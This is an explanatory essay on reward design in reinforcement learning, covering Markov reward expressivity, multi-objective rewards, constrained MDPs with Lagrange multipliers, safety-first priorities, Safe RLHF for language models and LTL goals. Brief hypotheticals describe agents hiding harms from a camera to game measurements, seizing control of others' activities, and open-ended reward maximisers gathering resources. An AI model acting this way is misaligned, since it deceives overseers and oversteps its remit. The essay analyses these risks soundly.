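In words, the utility of a history that begins with step t is the reward for that step plus the discounted utility of the rest. The formula follows from the fifth axiom. Let the empty history, in which nothing happens, have utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of step t alone. Applying the axiom to "t, then h" and "t, then nothing" gives u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t) × [u(h) − 0], and adding r(t) to both sides yields the formula. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

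Applying the formula repeatedly gives the usual return. For steps with rewards of 2, 1 and 4 and a discount of 0.5, the utility is 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) = 3.5. The discount may also vary from step to step. The theorem covers tasks that end because a discount of 0 at the final step means that nothing after it affects the utility.

The preferences determine the rewards except for their scale, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves the preferences unchanged. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) points out that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the whole reward function represents. Abel and Ho also stress that the theorem depends on how we choose to compare policies. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, its probability distribution over histories so far is always at least as preferred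 as the other's. Abel and Ho consider this natural, but not the only possibility.

The fifth axiom is necessary only if the reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends on the latest step alone. With the other four, each history h still has a utility, and the designer can define the reward for a new step t as the change it makes:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. However, calculating them may require a complete memory of everything that has happened.

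### Goals that are met or not met

A satisfiable goal fits the first four axioms because, if success has a utility of 1 and failure has a utility of 0, its expected utility is the probability of success. The theory does not require that more of something always be better, so a designer who accepts the reward hypothesis does not have to choose an open-ended quantity to maximise.

Whether the goal also has a Markov reward depends on what the goal requires. Suppose a broom begins with an empty cauldron and must leave it full. It can receive a reward of 1 whenever the cauldron becomes full and −1 whenever it stops being full. The total is 1 if the cauldron ends up full and 0 if it doesn't, whatever happened in between.

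Now suppose the broom has to rinse the cauldron before filling it, and its state shows only the water level. Filling the cauldron without rinsing it has a utility of 0, and so does rinsing without filling. By the formula, the utility of rinsing and then filling is r(rinse) + γ(rinse) × u(fill) = 0 + γ(rinse) × 0 = 0, but it should be 1. The designer can fix this by adding to the state whether the broom has rinsed the cauldron, and then rewarding filling only if it has.

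A satisficer's threshold is harder to express as a reward than a satisfiable goal is. Suppose a broom accepts any policy with at least a 95% chance of success and is indifferent among all the policies it accepts, including one with a 99% chance and one with a 95% chance. Mixing each of these, half and half, with a prospect that has a 93% chance gives 96%, which the broom accepts, and 94%, which it rejects. Mixing in the same prospect has turned indifference into a preference, which violates the independence axiom. No reward can reproduce this ranking, even if it can depend on the whole history. A pass/fail reward places every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one, but it also ranks the acceptable ones by their chance of success.

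### A task that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe a very small task that breaks the fifth axiom. An environment has two states with the same two actions in each, and the acceptable policies are those that act differently in the two states. For example, Sam's robot serves one drink at breakfast and one at lunch, and Sam wants one coffee and one tea in either order. The robot's state shows only which meal it is. Let b and l be the rewards at breakfast and lunch:

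| Breakfast | Lunch | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Tea | Yes | b(coffee) + l(tea) |
| Tea | Coffee | Yes | b(tea) + l(coffee) |
| Coffee | Coffee | No | b(coffee) + l(coffee) |
| Tea | Tea | No | b(tea) + l(tea) |

The totals of the two acceptable policies add up to b(coffee) + b(tea) + l(coffee) + l(tea), and so do the totals of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher totals than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be higher too, so no choice of rewards can rank the policies this way. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks the lunch rewards by the same factor in both sums.

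A reward can rank every acceptable policy above the unacceptable ones without ranking the acceptable ones equally. Suppose Sam now wants at least one coffee, so the only unacceptable policy is to serve two teas. If the three acceptable policies must have the same total reward, then coffee and tea must earn the same reward at each meal, and two teas will tie with the rest. If the totals may differ, the designer can give a reward of 1 for each coffee. This puts two teas at the bottom, but it also scores two coffees above one, so a maximiser will always serve two coffees even though Sam has no preference for two over one.

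Abel and colleagues give a more familiar example, in which a robot on a grid may choose any direction but must always move in that direction. If its state records only its position, no Markov reward ranks the four acceptable policies above all others. To see how common the problem is, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The result suggests that the drinks example is not a rare exception, although random sets are not a sample of the tasks people care about.

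The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward for any such task in a finite environment, or reports that none exists. But the designer needs to know the environment, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward that works in both.

### Adding memory

The drinks task is easy to write as a single reward once the state records what the robot served at breakfast. Lunch then splits into two states, "lunch after coffee" and "lunch after tea". The designer gives a reward of 1 for serving tea in the first state or coffee in the second, and 0 otherwise. Both acceptable policies total 1, and both unacceptable ones total 0. Similarly, for a robot on a grid, the state only has to record the robot's first move.

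Defenders of the reward hypothesis can therefore reply that the fault is in the state description, not in rewards. This is a good reply, but adding memory to the state gives the agent more to learn. Each yes-or-no fact the state records can double the number of states, so ten facts can multiply it by 1,024. A designer must also know in advance which facts will matter. One practical remedy is to attach a small memory to the reward itself, as reward machines do. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that, in a two-state environment, reward machines can express an ordering of policies that Markov rewards can't.

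Adding memory to the state fixes only violations of the fifth axiom. Even if the reward depends on the entire past, each history still has a single total reward, and ranking prospects by their expected total always satisfies the other four axioms. A better state description therefore can't make a single reward represent preferences that violate any of those four.

### Is one number enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) goes further than the reward hypothesis by proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, language and social skill, can arise because they help an agent to maximise reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. The paper's main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 0 until the final move and then +1 for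 a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead. The reward amounts to a pass/fail goal, since a narrow win scores the same as a crushing one. AlphaZero therefore shows that sophisticated behaviour doesn't require an open-ended quantity to maximise.

Silver and colleagues also wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that methods with several objectives solve special cases. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. An agent designed for lists can therefore handle a single reward, but an agent designed for a single reward can't handle a longer list.

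Weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose Sam's robot can make breakfast in three ways. Rushing scores 10 for speed and 0 for tidiness, fussing scores 0 and 10, and a balanced plan scores 4 on each. With a weight w on speed and 1 − w on tidiness, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no weights select the balanced plan.

How much of a problem this is for a single reward depends on what Sam wants. If only long-run averages matter, the robot can toss a coin each morning to choose between rushing and fussing, which averages 5 on both measures and beats the balanced plan. If each breakfast matters on its own, Sam's utility might be the lower of the day's two scores, which is 4 for the balanced plan and 0 for the others. A single reward can express this too, as long as the robot keeps track of both scores during breakfast.

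No single reward can represent Sam's preferences if Sam ranks policies by the lower of their two long-run averages. Rushing and fussing both score 0, but an even mixture of them scores 5. Sam is therefore indifferent between rushing and fussing but prefers an even mixture of the two to fussing alone, which violates independence. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking of policies that comes from combining several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards can too. A single Markov reward therefore cannot represent any rule that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum.

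A list of rewards can express more than a single reward, but it needs a rule for combining its entries. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some list of Markov rewards. For Sam's drinks, one reward could count coffees and another teas, and a policy would be acceptable if it averaged at least 1 on both. But a robot that tosses a coin to choose between two coffees and two teas also averages one of each, so it passes the test without ever serving an acceptable pair.

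Vamplew and colleagues also draw support from biology. Animals have many drives, including hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and the value of food relative to water changes as an animal gets hungrier. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out, a single function can combine many drives, and the state can include how hungry the animal is. According to the same paper, the difficulty comes from drives that only need to reach a minimum on average, because these can violate independence and continuity.

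The practical case for separate rewards is stronger, and it holds even when a single number could represent the preferences. An agent that learns about safety, speed and energy use separately can adapt quickly when its owner's priorities change. It can also report which objective it sacrificed for another, and defer to a person when it meets an unfamiliar trade-off. In one of Vamplew and colleagues' examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose AI has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. An AI that tracks the two separately can recognise that it doesn't know the right trade-off and, if there is time, shut the factory down safely.

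The two sides also disagree about danger. To show how much an agent could learn from a simple reward, Silver and colleagues imagine one that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. It might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and even build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues note that this closely resembles the paperclip maximiser. But the danger comes from the open-ended count, not from using a single number. A reward of 1 for the first pebble and nothing for any others is also a single number, while an agent with separate open-ended rewards for pebbles and shells could seek just as many resources.

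### Values with no common measure

Completeness is the axiom that most directly conflicts with ordinary moral thought. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask how anyone could measure happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and a breakfast, on the same scale. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

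Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If Sam were indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, adding a free orange juice to the breakfast would make Sam prefer it. If Sam can't compare them, Sam may still be unable to compare them after the juice is added, even though breakfast with juice is better than breakfast without it. No assignment of numbers reproduces this pattern. Equal numbers for the walk and the plain breakfast would put the breakfast with juice ahead of the walk, and unequal numbers would imply a preference that Sam doesn't have.

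An agent can choose between two options without judging the chosen one to be at least as good, so the need to act is not a reason to give every outcome a number. A person who can't compare two careers still picks one, and an agent could ask its owner instead of relying on an invented rate for trading one goal against another. Formal methods are still available without the completeness axiom, since the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory that omits it in 1962.

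Vamplew and colleagues add that moral values may be incommensurable, and that people and cultures disagree about them. Disagreement is a separate problem because two people might each have a complete ranking and still differ. The designer then has two possible reward functions and must decide whose to use. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan advise designers to know what the axioms exclude and stay open to other ways of describing goals, but they do not recommend abandoning rewards.

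### Attitudes to risk

Many people would prefer a guaranteed 5 litres of water to an even chance of 11 litres or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5 litres. Utility theory can represent this preference by giving each extra litre less utility than the last. If utility is the square root of the number of litres, the guaranteed option has a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × √11 ≈ 1.66. Such preferences satisfy the first four axioms.

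Skalse and Abate show that they generally have no Markov reward. They consider two Markov reward functions that put every conceivable trajectory in the same order, with a discount factor of at least 0.5. They prove that one return must then be a rescaled version of the other:

G₁ = b × G₂ + a, with b > 0

No Markov reward has a return equal to the square root of another reward's return, because a square root is not a rescaling. The value of the next few litres depends on how many the household already has. Going from 0 to 5 litres adds 2.24 to the square root, but going from 100 to 105 adds about 0.25. A reward that depends only on the latest step would be the same in both cases.

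Adding the running total to the state solves this problem, as it does for an objective that peaks at a target. Abel and Ho cite work from 2025 that does this for goals such as keeping a return within a range. Silver and colleagues state that rewards can represent risk-averse attitudes. This is correct in their framework because the environment can use the whole history to produce a reward, but it would be false for Markov rewards with a fixed state.

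The theorem also allows exceptions in particular environments. If an agent can never revisit a state, its current state may show what it has already earned, so a suitable Markov reward may exist. Skalse and Abate argue that this helps little in practice, because the designer would have to know the environment in detail and the reward would not work elsewhere.

Some attitudes to risk violate independence. In the best-known example, from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain €1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of €1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in each option, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain €1 million to prefer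 the 11% chance of €1 million too. No utility function fits both choices, and giving the agent a memory doesn't change that.

Bowling and colleagues respond to the objection that people behave irrationally by distinguishing people's goals from how they pursue them. A designer should not copy the Allais choices if they are mistakes, but if they express a reasonable concern for certainty, the reward hypothesis fails for the people who make them.

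### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate also identify modal tasks, which depend on what is possible. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to where it started. The agent never has to go back, so a record of what it did doesn't show whether it obeyed. Turner and colleagues' penalty for changes in an agent's abilities is also modal.

Formally, a modal reward depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as the modal reward does. But they also prove that no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the transition probabilities makes no real difference.

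Suppose a broom must always be able to get back to the workshop, and the pantry door locks behind anyone who enters. In this house, the designer can subtract 1 from the reward when the broom enters the pantry. If someone fits a handle on the inside, the penalty becomes pointless, and if the cellar door starts to jam, there is no penalty for entering the cellar. The designer would have to check every room again after each change. Giving the broom a memory wouldn't solve this, because a broom that has never entered the cellar has no experience of the jammed door. It needs a model of the house that it can use to work out where it might get stuck.

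Skalse and Abate expect modal instructions to be useful for agents trained in simulation and then deployed in the real world. If the simulation underestimates the risk of slipping into an unsafe state, an agent that avoids only unsafe states may stay right next to one. A modal instruction to avoid states from which the agent could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves a margin for such errors.

Skalse and Abate conclude that almost no multi-objective, risk-sensitive or modal tasks have a Markov reward, but they require the reward to reproduce the full ranking of policies. If the reward only has to make one chosen deterministic policy the best, a suitable reward always exists, at least when the policy depends only on the current state. The designer can give 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise, but this requires already knowing the right action in every state. Skalse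 and Abate use the stricter standard because learning rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training produces.

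## Should safety be a price, a limit or a first priority?

A designer can combine safety with an agent's goal in three ways. With a price, the agent incurs a penalty for each unit of harm. With a limit, the agent does as well as it can on the goal without exceeding a set amount of harm. With a first priority, the agent makes harm as unlikely as possible and considers the goal only when choosing between equally safe policies.

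Treating safety as a price, a limit or a first priority can lead to different behaviour even in a tiny problem. Suppose a broom can run or walk with its buckets. Running delivers 10 litres an hour and leaves one puddle, while walking delivers 4 litres and leaves none. If the broom's owner accepts at most half a puddle an hour on average, the best policy is to toss a coin each hour to decide whether to run or walk, which delivers an average of ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7 litres an hour. If the owner puts a dry floor first, the broom always walks.

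A price can't reliably produce the 7 litres. The broom always runs if the price of a puddle is below 6 litres, and always walks if it is above 6. At exactly 6, running scores 10 − 6 = 4, the same as walking, so every mixture of the two also scores 4. The best policy within the limit then ties with all the others, including one that breaks the limit.

### Finding a price that enforces a limit

The formal model of a limit is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds one or more cost functions to an ordinary MDP and sets a limit on each. If J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the agent must

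maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The usual method of solving this problem turns the limit d into a price that adjusts itself. It combines the return and the cost in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the price of a unit of cost and can't be negative. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price, which rises if the policy's cost exceeds the limit and falls if the cost is below it. If the agent would stay within the limit even without a price, the price falls to zero.

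Suppose the broom's price starts at 0 and each round rises or falls by the difference between the broom's cost and the limit. At first the broom runs, which exceeds the limit by half a puddle, so the price rises by 0.5 each round and reaches 6 after 12 rounds. If the broom runs once more, the price reaches 6.5 and the broom starts walking, which brings the price back to 6. The broom may then keep alternating between running and walking. Its average over many rounds is right, at 7 litres and half a puddle, but whenever training stops, the owner gets a broom that always runs or always walks.

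*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows this swinging in a simulation with one state and two actions. It occurs when the price adapts more slowly than the policy, as it did in nearly all published two-speed methods at the time. When the price adapts faster, the policy settles on the right mixture, although slowly and with some oscillation.

Another remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the limit. Without this penalty, every mixture of running and walking scores the same at a price of 6. With it, the equal mixture scores highest, so the policy can converge on that mixture.

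### Why a single reward can't replace a limit

Szepesvári uses CMDPs to argue against the reward hypothesis. Every finite MDP has an optimal policy that never randomises. If some fixed price turned a CMDP into an ordinary MDP with the same solutions, the CMDP would have such a policy too. But without randomising, the broom can deliver at most 4 litres, by walking, instead of the 7 it can deliver by randomising. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right price solves the problem the "scalarization fallacy".

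He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses each move a third of the time, Alice's average winnings are zero whatever she does, but she is protected against a change in his strategy only if she does the same. In the broom's case, a price of 6 makes it indifferent between all its policies, but only the equal mixture gives no reason to change the price.

A CMDP with n limits always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. Szepesvári concedes that even this little randomness may be hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, where people want decisions explained. But ruling out randomness makes it much harder to find a policy. Checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method is efficient on all large problems.

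A limit on an average also connects situations that seem unrelated. In Szepesvári's example, an agent starts in the left or the right room, and only its first step counts. Leaving the left room earns 1 on the goal but −1 on safety, while staying there earns 0 on both. Starting in the right room earns 1 on both. The average safety score must be at least 0. If the agent starts in the left room 60% of the time, it can leave on two out of three of those starts. If that rises to 75%, it can leave on only one in three. The best behaviour in the left room therefore depends on how often the agent starts in the right one, which never happens in an ordinary MDP.

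Bowling and colleagues trace the conflict to the axioms of independence and continuity. In their example, an agent goes left or right twice and receives separate scores for the goal and the constraint. The same reasoning applies to the broom.

- **Independence.** The owner prefers walking to running, because running breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin decides whether the broom follows the owner's choice or walks regardless. If the owner chooses walking, the result is 4 litres. If the owner chooses running, it is 7 litres with half a puddle, which is within the limit. The owner now prefers to choose running, although both options have changed in the same way.
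- **Continuity.** The owner ranks the equal mixture first, walking second and running third. Continuity requires some gamble between the first and the third to be exactly as good as walking. But any chance of always running pushes the expected cost above the limit, which makes the gamble worse than walking. With no such chance, the gamble is just the equal mixture, which is better than walking.

Whether this is a fault depends on the harm. An owner who can mop up one puddle every two hours has good reason to care about the average. But if the harm were an injury, it would be strange for a coin toss to make an unacceptable act acceptable.

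A designer can avoid this by setting a limit in every state instead of on the average. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that each state then needs its own multiplier, so a neural network has to estimate them. The standard updates make training oscillate severely, so they add a squared penalty. In their experiments, this version beat existing methods on both safety and return.

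### Stating limits instead of tuning weights

People often know how much of something they will tolerate but not what penalty would produce that amount. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) tested how much this matters when designing video game characters. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time.

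They first tried fixed penalties. For each rule they chose seven weights, ranging from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale, and they trained one agent for every combination:

| Rules | Agents trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All obeyed the rule, and many also did well at the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 obeyed both rules and did well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None obeyed all three and did well |

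A finer grid or a better search method might have found weights that worked. But each extra rule multiplies the number of combinations by seven, and testing each combination requires training an agent.

Roy and colleagues then used limits with multipliers. They gave each rule a pass/fail cost, such as 1 for each step in lava and 0 for any other step. The average cost is then the share of time spent in lava, so a designer can write "at most 1%". Earlier researchers, whose costs were in less familiar units, had to train an agent without limits first to find sensible thresholds.

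The agent learned to do the task when it had to follow any one of five rules. With all five, it obeyed the rules but failed at the task completely, because it settled into a harmless routine that it couldn't easily leave without breaking a rule. Roy and colleagues fixed this by requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. This made the task a goal to satisfy, with its own multiplier, and the agent met all the requirements. The method also worked with four rules in a larger and more realistic game world, although training took up to 50 million steps.

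An impossible limit causes a different failure. When Roy and colleagues required the agent never to touch the ground, the penalty multiplier for touching it grew without bound, and the agent's performance collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main task always added up to 1 kept training stable. This gives the agent a chance to recover if someone corrects the limit, but it doesn't show the designer that the limit is impossible.

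### Limits for language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes a method called Safe RLHF, in which one model scores how helpful a response is and another scores how harmful it is. Training maximises the average helpfulness score subject to a limit on the average harm score, using a multiplier that adjusts during training. Because the limit applies to an average, a language model can meet it and still produce a few very harmful responses among many harmless ones. If 99 responses have a harm score of 0 and one has a score of 50, the average is only 0.5.

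Training of this kind usually also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. This changes the result of the broom example, because the best policy at a fixed price λ then has a definite form:

π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r and c are the helpfulness and harm scores, and β sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model. The formula makes responses with a high net score more likely but doesn't rule out the others. Suppose a broom's reference policy is to run half the time. At a price of 6, running and walking have the same net score, so the broom still runs half the time. A fixed price can therefore select a mixture in this setting. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this fact to reduce the problem to finding the right price, a single number,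 and leaves the language model unchanged.

Other recent work tries to make the multipliers behave better during training. An average over all of training is little use to a developer who releases only the final model, so *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes updates under which the final policy provably converges. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a limit for each training example instead of one for the average, and compares the standard Lagrangian with the augmented one. With the best settings for each, the average violation among the worst 5% of test cases was 3.54 for the standard version and 2.499 for the augmented one. The standard version was also sensitive to the multiplier's step size, and a measure of ranking quality fell from 0.711 to 0.488 when the step size was reduced from 1 to 0.001. Designers who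 use multipliers therefore still have to tune how fast they change, even though they don't have to choose their values.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same approach to robots controlled by models that process images and language. It argues that a fixed penalty sets no safety boundary, so training can still favour a high-reward action that exceeds the cost budget. Its multiplier rises whenever the average cost of a batch of attempts is over the budget.

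Developers can also apply a limit while a model is writing. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents one method for this, SITAlign, as a form of Simon's satisficing. SITAlign still maximises one score, such as helpfulness, and satisfices only on the others. At each step it takes ten candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word), estimates how the finished response would score on each objective, and adjusts the candidates' probabilities using approximate multipliers.

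To choose a threshold, the researchers generated 20 responses to each prompt in a set and scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 rated more than 90% of the responses scoring at least −12 as harmless, so they used −12. In the main test, GPT-4 compared each method's responses with a baseline model's. Against that baseline, SITAlign won or tied on helpfulness more often than a leading method based on weighted sums, by a margin of 22.3%, but the weighted method did better on harmlessness. Raising SITAlign's threshold improved harmlessness up to a point and reduced helpfulness.

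The result shows that a threshold can stop a model from giving up helpfulness for harmlessness beyond the required level. It doesn't establish that −12 is safe enough, since up to a tenth of the responses above it were not judged harmless. GPT-4 was the judge both when the researchers chose the threshold and when they measured the results, so any consistent error in its judgements would affect both.

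### Putting safety first

An absolute priority, such as never risking a scald for a better drink, violates continuity but can still satisfy the other three axioms of utility theory. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences of this kind have a utility function whose values are lists of numbers. An agent compares two prospects by the expected value of the first number and looks at the second only if those expected values are exactly equal, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second.

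Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the lists must be. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a simple condition under which two numbers are enough. Its Safety First axiom assumes that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a prospect worse than every safe prospect. The bad outcome then has utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u measures how good it is. If a scald is the bad outcome, tea might have utility (0, 0) and coffee (0, 1). A gamble that gives a scald with probability 1 in 10,000 and coffee otherwise has a first number of −0.0001. This is lower than tea's 0, so the agent prefers tea.

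For a sequence of steps, the first number is the probability of staying safe throughout, minus 1. The second is the expected total reward, counting only rewards in futures that stay safe. If a step earns 5 and there is a 10% chance of disaster later, the step adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the second number.

Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has four steps to move around a small map. Leaving a green, red or blue state carries a 10% chance of disaster, while grey states are safe and pay various rewards. From the green state, the higher rewards are to the right, but going left gives a better chance of staying safe, so the agent goes left. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right to collect more reward. The agent has to track both safety and reward, because neither alone would explain both choices.

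In some ways a priority is easier to work with than a limit, because it preserves independence. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that an agent with ranked objectives has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, under a condition that requires every objective to be discounted. The proof doesn't directly cover the Safety First case, where the probability of safety isn't discounted, although an agent with a fixed number of steps can work backwards from the last step.

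### What a strict priority costs

Under Safety First, a difference in risk of one in a billion outweighs any gain. The agent must choose a plan that has a 1 in a billion risk of disaster and achieves nothing over one that has a 2 in a billion risk and would cure a disease. No finite penalty has this effect. With a penalty of a billion units for disaster, an agent would still accept a 1 in a billion risk for a little more than one unit of gain.

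Real plans almost never carry exactly the same risk, so an agent that puts safety first may hardly ever consider its second objective. When it estimates risks, it will find tiny differences between plans, and its choice will depend on errors in those estimates. The agent also maximises the probability of safety, and because it can never be quite sure that it is safe, it would use any amount of effort to remove the last traces of risk. If the harm includes accidents that the agent could have prevented, even doing nothing may not count as safe, and the agent might take control of other people's activities to prevent accidents.

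Putting the goal first doesn't solve this problem. Shakerinava and colleagues mention tasks in which an agent should first achieve a goal and then minimise the time it takes. A broom that ranked a full cauldron above saving effort would never save any effort, because another bucket would always make success slightly more likely.

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that ranked objectives suit only cases where people can't trade one objective for another, and that such cases may be uncommon. One possible use is to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment that separates it from other systems. This priority works best if many plans are certain to keep the system inside, because those plans tie exactly on containment and the agent can choose the most useful one.

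### Softer priorities

A designer can create more ties by counting safety only up to a threshold. The agent first gets as close to the threshold as it can, then maximises the goal among the policies that reach it. If some policy reaches the threshold, this has the same effect as a limit. If none does, a limit leaves the agent with no acceptable policy, but a thresholded priority still directs it to the safest one available. The designer can also let the agent give up a small, fixed amount of safety to do better on the goal.

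A soft trade-off function avoids thresholds altogether. It transforms each objective's score x and adds up the results, using for example

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

Each further gain counts for less, and each further loss counts for more. A goal score of 9 contributes 2.3, a harm score of −1 contributes −1.7, and a harm score of −3 contributes −19.1. A goal score of 9 therefore outweighs the smaller harm, but offsetting the larger one would take a goal score of about 194 million. The goal score needed to offset a harm rises steeply as the harm grows, but it is always finite.

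A comparison of this function with a thresholded priority used four small gridworlds. In two of them, agents had to carry bottles without dropping them. In the others, they had to move a crate without trapping it, or go through doors and close them behind them. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes, and each experiment was repeated 100 times. By the end, the two methods did equally well in every world except the crate world, where the thresholded priority did better.

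In the world with breakable bottles, the soft function had an advantage during learning. The thresholded agent sometimes stopped making progress at about episode 2,000 and caught up only at about episode 4,000. While it was still exploring, every action that would finish the task looked too risky, so it did nothing useful. Avoiding this stalling would benefit an agent that learns in the real world.

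The soft function was not clearly more robust than the threshold to changes in the scale of the harm scores. When the scores were between a hundredth and a hundred times their original size, the soft function did better in 5 of 16 cases and worse in 2. However, the threshold had been tuned to the original tasks, an advantage a designer could not count on in a new environment.

### When the price, limit or ranking is wrong

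The three approaches respond differently when circumstances change. The table shows what the broom does if it must either run, walk or mix the two:

| Situation | Price of 8 litres per puddle | Limit of half a puddle | Dry floor first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | Walks | Runs half the time | Walks |
| Running delivers 100 litres | Runs | Runs half the time | Walks |
| Walking leaves 0.6 puddles on average | Runs | Has no acceptable policy | Walks |

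A price suits harms that are common, small and repairable, and whose size people can estimate. If water becomes very valuable, it may be right to accept more puddles, and a price lets the agent do so. A mistake in the price may have no effect or a very large one. If the correct price of a puddle is 8 litres, the broom still walks at a price of 7 but runs all the time at 5.

A limit suits harms that people will tolerate up to a known amount, especially when nobody can predict how much the agent could gain by causing more. A small mistake in the limit usually has a small effect. If the owner writes 0.6 instead of 0.5, the broom runs 60% of the time and delivers 7.6 litres. But an agent has no reason to cause less harm than the limit allows, so it will use all of it whenever that helps with the goal. A limit that is too strict may leave the agent with no acceptable policy.

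Making a rule the first priority works well when an agent can be certain of following it and still do useful work. The designer doesn't have to set an exchange rate between the rule and other goals, but there is no limit to the harm that a wrong ranking can cause. If a designer ranks dry floors above clear fire exits, the broom will block an exit to prevent even the slightest risk of a puddle.

Stricter objectives also increase the incentive to interfere with measurements. At a price of 8, hiding a puddle from the camera is worth 8 litres to the broom. Under the limit of half a puddle, it is worth 6 litres, because each hidden puddle lets the broom run for one more hour instead of walking. If a dry floor comes first and the broom judges the floor only by the camera, hiding a puddle is worth more than any amount of water.

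## How is a pass/fail goal written for an agent that learns by reward?

Suppose a cleaning robot must reach its charger and never cross the wet floor. A designer can write this goal as a logical formula that each run either satisfies or violates. But a reinforcement learning agent learns from numerical rewards, so the designer must also translate the formula into rewards. The translation can change the goal, and even a faithful one may give the robot too little feedback to learn from.

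### Writing the goal as a formula

The usual language for such goals is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking the behaviour of computer systems. An LTL formula describes an endless sequence of steps. It starts from statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is at the charger", and combines them using "and", "or", "not" and four operators for time:

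| Operator | Written | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Next | X a | a is true at the next step |
| Eventually | F a | a is true now or at some later step |
| Always | G a | a is true now and at every later step |
| Until | a U b | b is true at some step, and a is true at every step before that |

"Until" is enough to define "eventually" and "always", as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains. "Eventually a" is the same as "true until a", and "always a" means that "not a" never happens. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the robot's goal is

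F charger ∧ G ¬wet

Many standard test tasks have equally short formulas. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives the formula G up for balancing a pole, and F G up for swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there.

Writing the formula also exposes an ambiguity in the English. "Never cross the wet floor" might apply only until the robot reaches the charger, in which case the goal is ¬wet U charger. A robot that charges and then rolls through a puddle satisfies this formula but not the one above. Once the robot has satisfied the "until" version, nothing it does later can undo that, whereas it can violate the "always" version at any time.

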